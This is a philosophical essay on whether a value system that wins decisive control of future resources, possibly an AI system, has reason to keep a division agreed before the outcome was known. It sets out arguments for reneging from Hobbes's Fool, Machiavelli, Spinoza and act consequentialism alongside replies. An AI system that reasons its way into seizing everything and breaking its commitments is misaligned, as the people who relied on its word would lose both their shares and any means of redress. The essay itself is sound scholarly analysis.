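# Whether a Winning Value System Has Reason to Keep a Division Agreed Before the Outcome Was Known

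## The deal and the winner's temptation

Parties who compete for the same prize sometimes agree, before anyone knows who will get it, that the winner will give the others a share. Mutual insurance rests on this idea. Members pay into a pot that covers whichever of them falls ill or loses a house to fire. A small literature applies the idea to control over the resources of the long-run future, with value systems as the parties. A value system is a set of ultimate aims together with the people, states or AI systems that act on it, and it can make an agreement only through those who hold it. The division is the agreement, made before the outcome is known, that gives each party a share of future resources whoever wins. The winner is the party that ends up able to take everything, and the losers are the parties that can no longer stop it.

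After the victory, handing over the agreed shares uses up resources that the winner could put toward its own aims, and the losers can no longer punish it for keeping everything. A winner that breaks the agreement and keeps everything reneges. The losers have reasons to want the winner not to renege, and a bystander may think it shabby. It is harder to say whether the winner's own values give it a reason to keep the agreement.

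*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes an early version of the bargain, in which two ideologies race to control the first artificial general intelligence and the winner can shape the future as it likes. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering even if most wild habitat is lost. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values total victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race is worth 50 to each. As a compromise, the welfarists could remove mainly the animals that the ecologists care about least, such as insects, and keep some of everything. Tomasik supposed that this might be worth a guaranteed 60 to each side. Both sides gain because they care about different things. Rivals who want the same resources can also gain from a compromise, provided that each extra unit is worth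 less to them than the one before.

### An even split of 10,000 units

Fin Moorhouse calculates that kind of gain in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Forethought, 2026). In his example, the United States and China don't yet know which of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take all future resources. Each has a 50% chance. The side that gains the advantage ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the other with 1.

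Both sides, he assumes, care about the order of magnitude of what they control. The value of an amount of resources is its base-10 logarithm, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Winning everything is then worth log₁₀(10,000) = 4, and losing is worth log₁₀(1) = 0. Without a division, each side faces a gamble worth

0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.

A guaranteed 100 units would be just as good as the gamble, because log₁₀(100) is 2. If the two sides instead agree to split the 10,000 units evenly, each gets 5,000 for certain. That is fifty times as much, and log₁₀(5,000) is about 3.70. Before anyone knows the outcome, the division is therefore better than the gamble for both sides, by 3.70 to 2.

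Suppose the United States then wins. Ex post (after the outcome is known), keeping the division gives it 5,000 units, worth 3.70, and reneging gives it 10,000, worth 4. Reneging is now better by 0.30, because the chance of losing, which made the division attractive, is gone. The ranking of the two options has reversed, although American values and the way of measuring them have not changed.

Doubling one's resources is worth 0.30 on this scale. That is small compared with what China has at stake, the difference between 3.70 and 0. But each side values only its own resources in the model, so the winner's calculation doesn't include the loser's 3.70. To outweigh the winner's gain on the model's own scale, a reason to keep the division must add something worth at least 0.30 that the model leaves out.

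The temptation also lowers what the division is worth when the parties sign it. If everyone expects the winner to renege, the agreement is worth 2 to each side, the same as the gamble without it. If the parties expect either winner to keep it with probability *q*, its value works out from Moorhouse's figures to about 2 + 1.7*q*. The whole gain therefore depends on the winner later choosing the option that ranks second on its own scale.

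### Regret and mistake

On the figures above, the winner did not make a bad deal, though it may feel that it did when it has to hand over 5,000 units. A householder whose house never burns down would have more money if she had bought no insurance, but she was not foolish to buy it. A party receives a share when it loses in exchange for paying out when it wins, and a party that would pay only when it had lost would be offering its rival nothing. Moorhouse notes that wagers and insurance contracts always have a winner and a loser in hindsight, and that both sides know this when they sign.

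Moorhouse separates this kind of regret from a real mistake, which is a flaw in reasoning given what the party could have known at the time. Someone might sign away a claim to future resources because she thinks she would have little use for them, and later see how much she could have done with them. In the two-power case, a side that carelessly put its chance of winning at 50% when it was really 97% would be making a mistake by accepting an even split, because given these values an even split suits both sides only when the odds are between about 8% and 92%. Moorhouse would let some impartial body void such agreements. He concedes that the body would have to tell mistakes from mere regret, and a winner looking for a way out has a strong incentive to present regret as a mistake.

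In a 1988 experiment, Baron and Hershey found that people rated the same decision more highly when it turned out well than when it turned out badly. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a preregistered replication with 692 online participants, compared with 20 in the original, in which outcomes again affected the ratings. A winner's feeling of having been cheated is therefore weak evidence that the terms were bad, though a particular winner may still be right.

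The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes at length an old version of this argument from Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes held that only something arising after a covenant could void it, so what did not stop a man from promising should not excuse him from performing. A party to the division knew when it signed that it might win and would then prefer to keep everything. The agreement was made to cover that case, so by this rule winning does not excuse the party from keeping it.

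### Why the parties must agree early, and why no court stands behind them

Waiting to bargain until things are clearer might reduce the temptation to renege, but by then there is little left to bargain over. Moorhouse measures the gain from a division as the number of the 10,000 units left after each side gets just enough to make it indifferent between agreeing and gambling. If the stronger side's chance of winning is *p*, it needs 10^(4*p*) units and the weaker side needs 10^(4(1−*p*)). In the table, the units needed are calculated from these formulas and rounded, and the last column is Moorhouse's.

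| Stronger side's chance | Units it needs | Units the weaker side needs | Left over, as share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 8.8% |

At even odds, both sides would accept almost any split, from 1% to 99%. At 95 to 5, the stronger side already refuses an even split, because its gamble is as good as a guaranteed 6,310 of the 10,000 units. Some division is acceptable to both sides at any odds short of certainty, but it becomes more lopsided as *p* rises. When *p* reaches 100%, the stronger side needs all 10,000 units and there is nothing to trade. A winner is in this position, which is why nobody could negotiate the division with it afresh.

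Waiting reduces the expected surplus even when the odds are already uneven. If one side has an 80% chance of winning, the surplus is about 8,400 units. Suppose next year's news is equally likely to move that chance to 95% or 65%. (These average 80% because well-informed parties would already have adjusted the odds for any change they expected.) The surplus would then be about 3,700 or 9,600, for an average of about 6,600. The loss if the chance rises to 95% outweighs the gain if it falls to 65%, and Moorhouse proves that the loss outweighs the gain from any starting odds, given the logarithmic values. The stronger side may still be tempted to hold out for better terms, but the weaker side can offer it a larger share of today's surplus, leaving both better off than if they waited.

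One reader questioned whether such agreements must be made early or never. Commenting on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, the summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, the reader suggested that some kinds of agent might not need to sign anything in advance, because they would think the matter through afterwards and share the gains as if they had insured one another. The comment is only a few lines long and depends on an unusual theory of choice, but it raises the possibility that the winner's reason to share does not come from having signed.

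Private parties can enforce an agreement by suing, or by placing money with a third party before the outcome is known. Great powers have no higher authority to appeal to. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, treats this as one of the basic causes of war, because states may be unable to bind themselves to an agreement that both prefer to fighting, and may have incentives to renege on it. Other states can shun an ordinary treaty-breaker and cut its trade, but they could not constrain a winner in the sense used here this way. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, another essay on LessWrong, argues that this is true by definition. If the rest of the world could constrain a country, even through a treaty it had signed earlier, that country would not have a decisive strategic advantage. Tomasik had already remarked that compromises depend on clear mechanisms for maintaining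 them, and that these are much harder to find once one faction has no opposition left.

Moorhouse considers ways round this, such as AI systems built to carry out the terms even against their makers' later wishes, and says he is unsure but more hopeful than not. He and William MacAskill had already suggested, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), that superintelligence could make "iron-clad contracts" possible. If such a device works, the winner cannot renege, so whether it has reason to keep the deal matters in practice only when the device is missing or has failed.

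### What it means for the winner to have a reason

The question is whether the winner has a normative reason to keep the division, meaning a consideration that counts in favour of keeping it. A motivating reason, by contrast, explains why somebody did something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) sets out the distinction. A winner might keep the division out of habit or confusion without having a good reason to, or renege despite having an excellent one. Even if the winner has a reason to keep the division, other considerations may outweigh it.

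Even so, "the winner has a reason to keep the division" can mean three quite different things.

Saying that the winner has a reason to keep the division can mean that keeping it serves something the winner cares about. Bernard Williams, in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), called the claim that someone has a reason "internal" when it is true only if the person has some motive that the act would serve. The motive need not be selfish or a desire for more of anything. Williams counted loyalties, patterns of emotional reaction and commitments to projects, and he allowed that a person might have a reason they hadn't noticed but would discover through careful deliberation. The winner's reasons in this sense can therefore include much more than the 4 and the 3.70. A value system that prized good faith for its own sake would have a reason to keep the division. A value system that cared only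 about filling the future with happy lives would have one if keeping faith led to more of them, and much of the argument is about whether it does.

It can also mean that the holders of the winning value system have a reason because they promised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that obligations from promises are odd because people take them on voluntarily, owe them only to those who received the promise, and seem to create them by a mere act of will, which David Hume found about as mysterious as transubstantiation. If such obligations exist, the losers are owed their shares, whether or not handing them over advances the winner's aims.

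A reason to keep the division can also be one that only outsiders would cite. Williams's example is Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. The family would not withdraw the claim on learning this, so they must mean that the reason holds whatever Owen wants. Williams called such claims "external" and doubted that any of them are true. Moorhouse argues that a shared future would concentrate power less and leave more room for moral diversity than a future under one ruler. To a winner that is sure of its own values and indifferent to diversity, this part of the public case for a division looks like the Wingrave family's claim. It gives the winner a reason from its own point of view only if the winner has some doubt about its values or some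 liking for variety.

The dispute over reneging is mainly about reasons that come from the winner's values and reasons that come from the promise, though it is contested whether these are separate. Suppose that reneging is wrong for the winner whatever it wants, and that nobody can do wrong without having a reason against it. Then some reasons do not depend on what one wants, and a promise could supply one. Anyone who thinks every reason rests on a desire must reject one of these suppositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the tension between the three claims as a central problem of the field.

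People who hold a value system usually care about other things too. A person whose ultimate aim is to maximise happiness also has friends, a conscience, and a dislike of breaking her word, and any of these may give her a reason to keep the deal that her ultimate aim does not. An AI system built to pursue one set of aims and nothing else might have no such further reasons. On Williams's account, its promise would then matter to it only as far as those aims made it matter, whereas on the view that promises bind by themselves, it would still owe the losers their shares.

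## The case for breaking the deal, and why maximizing views seem to allow it

### Promises that last as long as their reasons

In "Of Other Laws of Nature", chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes gives the case for reneging to a character he calls the Fool. The Fool argues that each person has to look after his own preservation and contentment, so it is reasonable to keep or break agreements according to which brings more benefit. He admits that people may call the breach unjust, but he doubts that injustice is always unreasonable, above all when it puts someone beyond "the power of other men". His example is a man who takes a kingdom by unjust violence and whom nobody can hurt afterwards. A winner, as defined earlier, is in that man's position.

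Hobbes called this reasoning false and gave two replies. The first is that rebellion will probably ruin the rebel, and a foolish gamble does not become wise because it happens to succeed. The second is that no one in a state of war can survive without allies. Someone who openly thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can join them, or stay among them, only if they make a mistake, and he cannot sensibly count on that. These are good reasons not to plan a breach while the contest is still open. They have much less force for a winner, which no longer faces that gamble or needs allies. Hobbes added that a successful usurper teaches others to do the same, but losers who can no longer resist cannot follow the example. David Gauthier later based the reply on the disposition to keep agreements instead of the individual act of keeping one.

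Hobbes might not have counted the division as a covenant, since he held that mutual promises are invalid where no common power can enforce them. He made an exception where one side has already done its part. In a division only the winner has anything to hand over, but the losers may have done their part in another way, for instance by not striking early because they trusted the agreement. Hobbes would then say that it is reasonable for the winner to hand over the losers' shares, again because the winner needs allies.

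Niccolò Machiavelli had been blunter more than a century earlier. Chapter 18 of *The Prince* advises a wise ruler not to keep his word when doing so may be turned against him and the reasons that led him to give it no longer exist. The winner agreed to the division because it might lose, and that reason no longer exists. Giving half of all resources to a former rival could also revive a danger the winner has just removed, so both conditions may hold. But Machiavelli excuses the ruler because men are bad and would not keep faith with him either, and he grants that his advice would be wrong if men were entirely good. A winner with good evidence that the losers would have kept the deal cannot use this excuse.

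Spinoza, in *A Theological-Political Treatise* (1670), made the idea into a general theory. He took it as a law of human nature that people give up what they judge to be good only in the hope of something better or for fear of something worse. He also held that a person's natural right extends as far as his power. He concluded that a compact is valid only while it is useful, and that it is foolish to ask someone to keep faith forever without making sure that breaking it would do him more harm than good. He thought a strong state that breaks a treaty does no wrong, because nobody in his senses would trust a ruler who has the will and the power to do as he likes. If Spinoza's law of human nature is true, the winner will do whatever seems best to it, which could still mean keeping the deal if it greatly valued keeping its word.

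Spinoza also argued, without appealing to self-interest, that a ruler who keeps a promise that harms his dominion breaks his promise to his own subjects. A winning government could similarly claim that the resources belong to its people and that it has no right to give them away. This argument is serious if leaders signed the division without their people's knowledge, but much weaker if the people accepted the division themselves when they too might have lost.

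### What a promise is worth to an act consequentialist

Hobbes, Machiavelli and Spinoza were mostly concerned with people and rulers seeking their own safety and advantage. A winner that instead wants to do as much good as possible may still find that the promise gives it little reason to share. Act consequentialists hold that the right act in each case is the one with the best consequences. *Consequentialism and Promises* (Liberman 2020) explains that, on this view, promises matter because of their effects. The recipient of a promise forms expectations and may plan around them. If A promises to drive B to the airport and B makes no other arrangements, A's failure to appear does more harm than if he had never offered. A promise also reassures the recipient in the meantime, and each kept promise helps sustain a convention that lets strangers cooperate.

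This view is a fair account of much of ordinary promising. Liberman reports that the legal scholar P. S. Atiyah, who did not hold the view himself, observed that it explains why a promise must be communicated and accepted before it binds, why promises given under fraud or coercion do not count, and why people may break a promise to avert a disaster.

After a final victory, however, most of these benefits have already arrived or no longer matter to the winner. The parties enjoyed their peace of mind before the outcome was known, and reneging cannot take that back. The losers will be bitterly disappointed, and some will have made plans that depend on their shares. A winner that cares about everyone's happiness has to count this against reneging, but it might be able to give the losers pleasant lives with a small part of the resources and use the rest in ways it considers better. *A plethora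 of promises* (Cholbi, 2013) describes the long-term harm of a breach as a loss of trust that discourages cooperation. A winner that can take what it wants no longer depends on the losers' cooperation, though it may still depend on its own members, who will have seen whether it keeps its word.

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, whom Liberman quotes, thought that in ordinary cases there is "scarcely any advantage that can counterbalance the harm" of breaking a definite promise, because it is so important that people can rely on each other. But he allowed exceptions in unusual cases, and taking control of the whole future would be an extremely unusual one.

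Cholbi argues that utilitarians who ground promises in this way must also accept a wide duty to make promises, because a promise that is best to keep is often best to make as well. But an agreement to divide can be best to make and not best to keep. An act consequentialist should sign if the other parties would believe its promise, since its expected results are better with a division than without one, but it should renege if it wins.

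### Dying wishes and secret breaches

The first objection in Liberman's survey comes from W. D. Ross, who in 1930 imagined a promise that would produce 1,000 units of good for its recipient if kept, and 1,001 units for somebody else if broken. The totals already include the recipient's disappointment and any damage to the practice of promising. Act consequentialists have to say that one should break the promise. Ross thought common sense requires a much greater difference to justify breaking a promise.

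A winner could accept Ross's point and still renege, because the 5,000 units out of 10,000 that it would gain in the two-power example may be a large enough difference. But Ross's units measure the same good whoever receives them, so everyone can agree that 1,001 is more than 1,000, whereas the parties to a division disagree about what is good. The losers may consider resources that the winner thinks well spent to be wasted or even harmful, as animal welfarists might if deep ecologists preserved the suffering of wild animals. The winner's gain is measured by its own values, and each loser could have calculated a similar gain had it won.

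Ross's example of a deathbed promise is closer to the winner's situation. B promises a dying man, A, that he will give A's property to C, who knows nothing of the promise, though D would make better use of the property. Breaking the promise would disappoint no one, but Ross claimed that honest people would still recognise a duty to C. Philosophers have also used examples of secret promises, where neither the recipient nor anyone else will find out what happened. The division could be similar if the losers died out, or if their descendants never learned that a share was theirs.

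Some act consequentialists accept the result. In *Promising, Expecting, and Utility*, Narveson (1971) asked "to what extent" people should keep promises, as well as why. Liberman reports Narveson's view that most people would not bother to keep a promise if the recipient had clearly stopped caring. That view does not release a winner from the deal when the losers are alive and want their shares.

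Alastair Norcross offered a different explanation, using a case in which John promises his dying grandfather to return a nearly worthless stolen statue to an abandoned temple, and a merchant then offers him a moderate sum for it. Norcross holds that selling would be right if it had the best results. But John may do more good over his life if he is so committed to keeping his promises that he cannot sell, and this may be why people hesitate to blame him for keeping this one. Liberman doubts that the explanation covers every case. For the winner, most of the good that comes from being firmly disposed to keep promises is already in the past. Act consequentialists have no objection to the winner dropping that disposition now, if it can. If it can't, it will hand over the shares, and they will consider that a mistake caused by a disposition that was good to have.

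Atiyah's point about uncertainty is more troublesome for the winner. People often cannot tell whether keeping a promise will do more good, and they lean towards their own interests, so they do better to follow a rule of keeping promises. A party that calculates that it should take everything should therefore be suspicious of the result. It may have overestimated how secure its victory is, or how well it will use what it takes. But this only gives the winner a reason to check its calculations, and that reason weakens as its knowledge improves. The winner would also be just as prone to bias in favour of its own values if there had never been a promise.

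Liberman herself thinks a promise can bind even when nothing good comes of keeping it. On a delayed flight, Alyssa promises a stranger that she will post a one-star review of the airline. He will never find out whether she did, and writing it would waste a few minutes. Liberman thinks Alyssa has at least a weak obligation to write it. Such an obligation would be far too weak to stop a winner from breaking the deal with half the future at stake, unless its strength grows with the size of the promise. Peter Singer observed that such cases cannot persuade anyone who trusts act utilitarianism more than ordinary moral convictions. Liberman adds that critics of act utilitarianism have no reason to give up their convictions for a principle they never found compelling.

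### Hodgson's circle

In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), D. H. Hodgson argued that promising would break down even among people who agreed about what is good. He imagined a society of perfect act-utilitarians, who always do what produces the most welfare, never miscalculate, and know all this about one another. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethics Handout 15* sets out his argument in eleven steps, which reduce to these:

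1. Promises are valuable because the people who receive them can plan on them.
2. A perfect act-utilitarian keeps a promise only when keeping it has the best consequences.
3. Keeping it has the best consequences only if the recipient expects it. If she expects nothing, she has planned nothing, and a breach costs her little.
4. The recipient knows this. So she will expect him to keep it only if she thinks he believes that she expects it.
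5. He has no reason to believe that until she has formed the expectation, and she has no reason to form it until he believes it.
6. Promises therefore give nobody grounds for relying on anyone, and the society loses a practice that its own members consider very valuable.

The handout notes that the argument, if sound, would prove that people do better if they don't live by act utilitarianism, not that the theory is false.

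In Hodgson's circle, the promisor would have good reason to keep his word if the recipient expected him to. Anything that created this expectation would therefore lead him to fulfill it, and most replies to Hodgson look for a way to create it. The problem after a victory is different, because keeping everything may be better according to the winner's values even if the losers are completely confident that they will get their shares.

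Singer's "Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?" (1972) contains several replies, which the handout summarises and criticises. One is that perfect act-utilitarians would hardly ever have a reason to lie or break a promise. That may be roughly true among people who want the same things, but a winner with rival aims has an obvious reason to do so. Another is that the truth has a better chance of helping even a listener who only half believes it, because a statement can be true in only one way but false in many. The handout objects that this advantage disappears when a question has only two answers, such as whether the winner will pay.

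Singer also proposed treating a promise as a sincere forecast. "I promise to do it" would mean roughly "I now think that doing it will be best, taking your expectations into account, and I predict that I will do it." According to the handout, such a promise would probably be less useful than an ordinary one, because the speaker may change his mind. It would be nearly useless for the division, because each party would only be announcing that it will share if sharing still seems best after it has won, and the others can already work out that it won't seem best.

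Finally, Singer suggested that because the practice of promising is valuable, each person has a reason to support it by keeping their word. The handout replies that one breach does very little damage to the practice, so this reason is weak and easily outweighed. It is weaker still for a winner that has no further use for promises from its rivals. Hodgson thought that people who cultivated a habit of keeping promises, even when a breach would be better, would already have given up part of act utilitarianism.

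David Lewis and Allan Gibbard replied to Hodgson by treating the matter as a coordination problem, in which each person does best by matching what the others do. Lewis relied on precedent. If people have solved similar problems in a certain way before, each has reason to expect the others to do so again and to act accordingly, and the reason is stronger the more similar the problems are. Gibbard replied in his 1971 dissertation and returned to the subject in the essay "Act-Utilitarian Agreements". Adrian Piper, who describes both replies in *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, objects that they beg the question, because a society that publicly recognised only the principle of utility could not have established the precedents in the first place.

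Even if Piper is wrong about this, precedent does not help the losers much. Nobody has ever won everything before, so there is no closely similar case. More importantly, the winner is not in a coordination problem, because it gains a great deal by departing alone from the expected pattern. A long record of kept promises would raise the losers' expectations, and so their disappointment if the deal were broken, but it would not remove that gain.

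In a prisoner's dilemma, each party has an act that is best for it whatever the others do, yet all of them end up worse off if each performs it. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, proves that this cannot happen to people who are all trying to maximise the same total. If they switch, one at a time, from any pattern of behaviour to the act that is best whatever the others do, no switch can lower the total, so the final result cannot be worse than the starting point. The proof fails if the parties are maximising different things, as the parties to a division are, since they would have nothing to divide if they all had the same aims.

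Regan considers coordination among act-utilitarians the easiest of Hodgson's problems. He thinks it harder to show that they can convince distrustful outsiders of their good faith, or convince criminals that they will punish. So he turns to Hodgson's argument about a dictator, Rex, whom everyone knows to be an act-utilitarian and who punishes only to deter. The argument assumes a fixed number of opportunities to offend. Punishing the last offence would deter nobody, so Rex will not punish it. Everyone knows this, so punishing the offence before it would not make anyone fear punishment for the last one, and Rex will not punish that either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier offence, so Rex will punish none of them.

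Regan replies that Hodgson has assumed what he needed to prove, that nothing Rex does can change what people expect of him. If potential offenders learn from what Rex does, early punishments do more good than harm. Regan concentrates on cases with no known last occasion, since real offenders cannot tell which offence will be the last. His positive case that act-utilitarians can influence expectations is the question "Why not?", and he claims only to have refuted Hodgson's argument.

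A winner may well be able to tell that paying out the shares is the last time a rival's opinion of its word can affect anything it wants. If the shares fall due in instalments over a very long time, each payment will strengthen the losers' expectation of the next, but their expectations are of no use to the winner. Regan accepts the corresponding result for Rex, saying that an act-utilitarian is right not to punish when punishment cannot change what anyone expects, and that this counts in favour of the theory. By the same reasoning, an act consequentialist winner would regard payment as a waste.

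The other parties can follow this reasoning before they sign, so they have little reason to rely on a promise from a party they know to be an act consequentialist with no separate commitment to keeping its word.

### Counting the breach as bad in itself

A consequentialist can try to avoid this by counting promise-keeping as good in itself, which Philip Pettit has suggested in passing it could be. Liberman points out that this would deal with many of the counterexamples, because the value of keeping the promise would often be enough to make keeping it the better option. She also reports Peter Railton's objection that consequentialists are supposed to explain moral goodness by goods that are not themselves moral, such as pleasure or friendship. Railton argues that keeping a promise is good only as an expression of moral qualities such as integrity or loyalty.

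One reply to Railton's objection traces the value of promise-keeping to something clearly non-moral. Liberman's candidates include trust between strangers, lasting personal relationships and cooperation in groups. A winner that can do without the losers has little use for any of these with them, so this defence doesn't solve the original problem. The repair helps only if breaking a promise is bad even when nothing else depends on keeping it.

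The breach would also have to be very bad to outweigh the gain from it. Suppose that the winner's values are linear, so that every extra unit of resources counts as much as the last, and that ten parties agreed to split 10,000 units equally. Keeping the deal leaves the winner with 1,000. A single breach would have to be worse than losing the other 9,000 units, which is nine-tenths of everything the winner could achieve. A value system that gave this much weight to keeping its promises would be hard to recognise as one devoted mainly to what resources can produce. If a breach is equally bad whoever commits it, the winner should also be willing to give up nine-tenths of what it could achieve to prevent two strangers from breaking a comparable deal. It should even break its own promise if that would stop two equally bad breaches elsewhere.

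Michael Smith has proposed a version in which value is relative to the agent, so that my keeping my promises can matter to me in a way that your keeping yours need not. That would remove the odd implications about strangers but would not change the size of the weight.

The repair is more believable for winners with diminishing values. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, an even split between two powers gives the winner 0.30 less than total victory, which is worth 4. For the winner to keep the deal, a breach would have to be about as bad as losing half of one's resources. Many people have given up half of what they owned to keep their word, so a value system that puts this much weight on good faith is not strange. With ten equal parties, the loss rises to 1, which is equivalent to losing nine-tenths of one's resources.

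Breaking a promise might also be worse the larger the promise is, so that withholding half the future is far worse than failing to post a review. If every unit withheld counts as at least one unit of harm, the winner will always keep the deal. But then, only because it promised, it gives the losers' claim at least as much weight as its own use of the resources, and this is hard to distinguish from the view that promises create obligations.

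### Counting the losers' wishes

Preference utilitarians reach a different conclusion without any such addition. They hold that the best outcome is the one that most satisfies people's preferences, weighted by strength, so a preference utilitarian that wins counts the losers' wish for their shares directly. Suppose that the logarithmic scales of the two powers measure the strength of their preferences in the same way. If the winner keeps the division, the total is 3.70 + 3.70 = 7.40. If it reneges, the total is 4 + 0 = 4, so it has a strong reason to share.

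A winner that counts only happiness would not get the same result. It has to count the losers' distress, but it can prevent or relieve that distress without keeping the deal, for example by hiding the breach from the losers or entertaining them. On most versions of preference utilitarianism, neither would be enough, because the losers want the shares themselves, and a wish can go unfulfilled without the person knowing. Preference utilitarians can also use this point to answer the cases of secret promises, and some of the deathbed cases if they count the wishes of the dead.

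The promise itself has little effect on this calculation. The total of 7.40 would favor an even split even if the parties had never signed anything. If they had agreed on 90% for the winner and 10% for the loser, keeping the agreement would produce a total of about 6.95, so the winner should hand over more than it promised. With linear preferences of equal strength, every division gives practically the same total. The promise could then make a difference, because the losers' disappointment at a breach could be enough to make keeping it the better choice.

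The losers also have to worry about which preferences the winner will count. Some preference utilitarians exclude preferences that aren't about a person's own life, which might rule out a deep ecologist's wish for distant ecosystems to exist. Others would count the preferences of new beings, and a winner could create enormous numbers of beings that want what it wants. A preference utilitarian is a safer partner than a winner that cares only about its own use of resources, but how much safer depends on these details, which the parties would want to settle before signing.

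### Faith with heretics

People who do not judge acts by their total consequences have also claimed a right to break promises to rivals. Jan Hus, a Bohemian preacher accused of heresy, travelled in 1414 to the Council of Constance, a general council of the Western church, with a safe-conduct from Sigismund, the German king. Churchmen there arrested him within a month, and Sigismund protested but eventually gave way. The council condemned Hus, and the secular authorities burned him in July 1415. Later that year the council declared that a ruler's safe-conduct could not prevent a church court from trying a heretic.

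Protestants long cited the case as proof that Catholics thought they need not keep faith with heretics. Catholic defenders answered that Sigismund could not sign away a jurisdiction that belonged to the church. This resembles Spinoza's argument that a ruler may not give away what he holds for his subjects. Whichever reading is fairer to the council, a party that believes its rival is in error and that the truth comes first can consider itself as fully released from its word as a party that calculates the benefits of breaking it.

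Although Hobbes gave the Fool strong arguments, he rejected the exception for heretics. He argued that if a man's fault is enough to release us from our covenant, it should have been enough to stop us from making it. The parties to a division knew each other's values when they signed, and knew that any of them might win, so a winner cannot later treat the losers' errors as new information. Spinoza also thought that people who had transferred their rights to a heathen ruler should keep their word to him, unless God had specially exempted them by indisputable revelation. He noted that Christian rulers readily made treaties with the Turks.

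In *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), Locke was concerned more with how others should treat people who hold such a doctrine than with whether it is true. He observed that no sect openly teaches that its members may break their promises, but some teach that faith is not to be kept with heretics. Since these sects decide who the heretics are, they are claiming "the privilege of breaking faith" for themselves. Locke argued that such people ask for toleration only until they are strong enough to seize the government and their fellow subjects' property, and concluded that they have no right to toleration.

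A party that signs while it may lose and intends to renege if it wins is in the same position as a sect that asks for toleration while it is weak and intends to deny it to others once it is strong. Locke's answer to such a sect gives the other parties a reason to leave this party out of the deal. An act consequentialist might protest that it claims no special privilege, since it would allow anyone to break a promise when that is best. This would not reassure the others much, because each party judges what is best by its own values, just as each sect decides who is a heretic.

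Locke's test is hard to apply, because it requires the parties to infer from a doctrine what its holders will do. Locke excluded atheists because he thought promises and oaths could not bind someone who denies God. Few people would now accept that inference, and parties that judged each other in the same way could exclude value systems whose holders would have kept the deal. His remedy also has to be used early, because the others have nothing left to withhold once one side has won. The magistrate can refuse toleration while the sect is still weaker, and the other parties can refuse to sign while the outcome is still open.

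## Promissory obligation: the promise binds whoever wins

For an act consequentialist, the winner's only reasons to keep the agreement come from the effects of keeping it. Many philosophers think instead that the winner owes the losers their shares because it promised them, and would still owe them even if handing them over did no good. Most people think of ordinary debts this way. But it is hard to explain how saying "I promise" can create an obligation, and the proposed explanations differ on what remains of that obligation once the losers can no longer enforce it.

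Liberman (2020) describes three kinds of explanation of why promises bind. Normative power accounts trace the duty to people's ability to bind themselves by declaring that they do so. Expectation accounts trace it to the beliefs that a promisor creates in the recipient of the promise. Practice accounts trace it to a valuable custom of promising, on which promise-breakers free-ride.

### A power to bind oneself

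The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the most influential power account. He defines a normative power, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as an ability to change duties, rights or status by an act intended to change them, which people have because it is desirable that they have it. Raz thought the power to promise desirable because it gives people more control over their lives. Someone who can promise can start joint projects that nobody would join if they could only predict what she would do. In the example of the two great powers, the ability to promise turns a gamble worth 2 to each side into a guaranteed share worth 3.70.

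Raz also held that a promise gives the promisor both a reason to do what he promised and an "exclusionary" reason, which is a reason to disregard certain other reasons. Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, illustrates this with a promise to go on holiday with a friend. A conscientious person who then receives a more attractive invitation ignores its attractions rather than weighing them against the promise. On this account, the winner goes wrong as soon as it compares 4 with 3.70. The extra 0.30 is a real gain, but the promise clearly excludes it from consideration, because the parties made the promise to settle exactly that choice.

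The exclusion has limits. Owens thinks that someone injured just before the holiday should take her health into account, and that the promise stops binding her if the injury is serious enough to justify staying at home. A winner could reason the same way if it needed the losers' share to keep its own people alive, but not if it only wanted more of what it already had, unless the size of the gain makes a difference.

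The losers' weakness does not affect the duty. *A Simple Theory of Promising* (Owens 2006) argues that people want authority over what others do for its own sake, as well as wanting to know what others will do. It challenges the common view that promises serve the interest in knowing. If you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to require you to drive me. For the losers, this authority is most of what they bargained for, since defeat takes away every other kind of control over the future. It would be useless to anyone who signs for fear of losing if it vanished when its holder became weak.

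It also doesn't matter whether the losers still expect their share. The winner bound itself by communicating its intention to do so, and only the losers can release it. That tempts the winner to seek a waiver from people who cannot resist and may sign anything, but a threat that would void a promise should also void a waiver.

The case is harder if the losers have died out. The dead cannot demand that a promise be kept or release the promisor from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Taylor objects that authority views like Owens's therefore cannot explain promises to the dead or the absent. Albrecht (2018) suggests that someone already responsible for the recipient can sometimes stand in for her, as a parent can accept a promise on behalf of a small child. The parties to a division could likewise name trustees in advance to stand in for whoever loses.

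The wording of the division also matters. If the winner promised 5,000 units to living deep ecologists, nobody can receive them after the last ecologist has died. If it promised to spend 5,000 units on preserving wild ecosystems, it can still do so. A winner that had killed the losers could not use their absence as an excuse. Similarly, under treaty law, a state cannot claim that performance is impossible if its own breach made it so.

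Even if the winner has such an obligation, it may not have a reason to fulfil it. Raz (2024), in *Is There a Reason to Keep Promises?*, starts from the difficulty of saying what the reason is. The reasons that promises create are "content-independent", which means that they don't depend on what the person promised to do, so nothing about the promised act explains why one should do it. It may be good that people can bind themselves, but that is not obviously a reason to keep a promise on an occasion when keeping it does no good. Owens claims that a promise makes sense of keeping it and that a breach wrongs somebody, but he leaves open whether every obligation supplies at least some reason to fulfil it. A winner could agree that breaking the agreement would wrong the losers and still question whether it had a reason to keep it.

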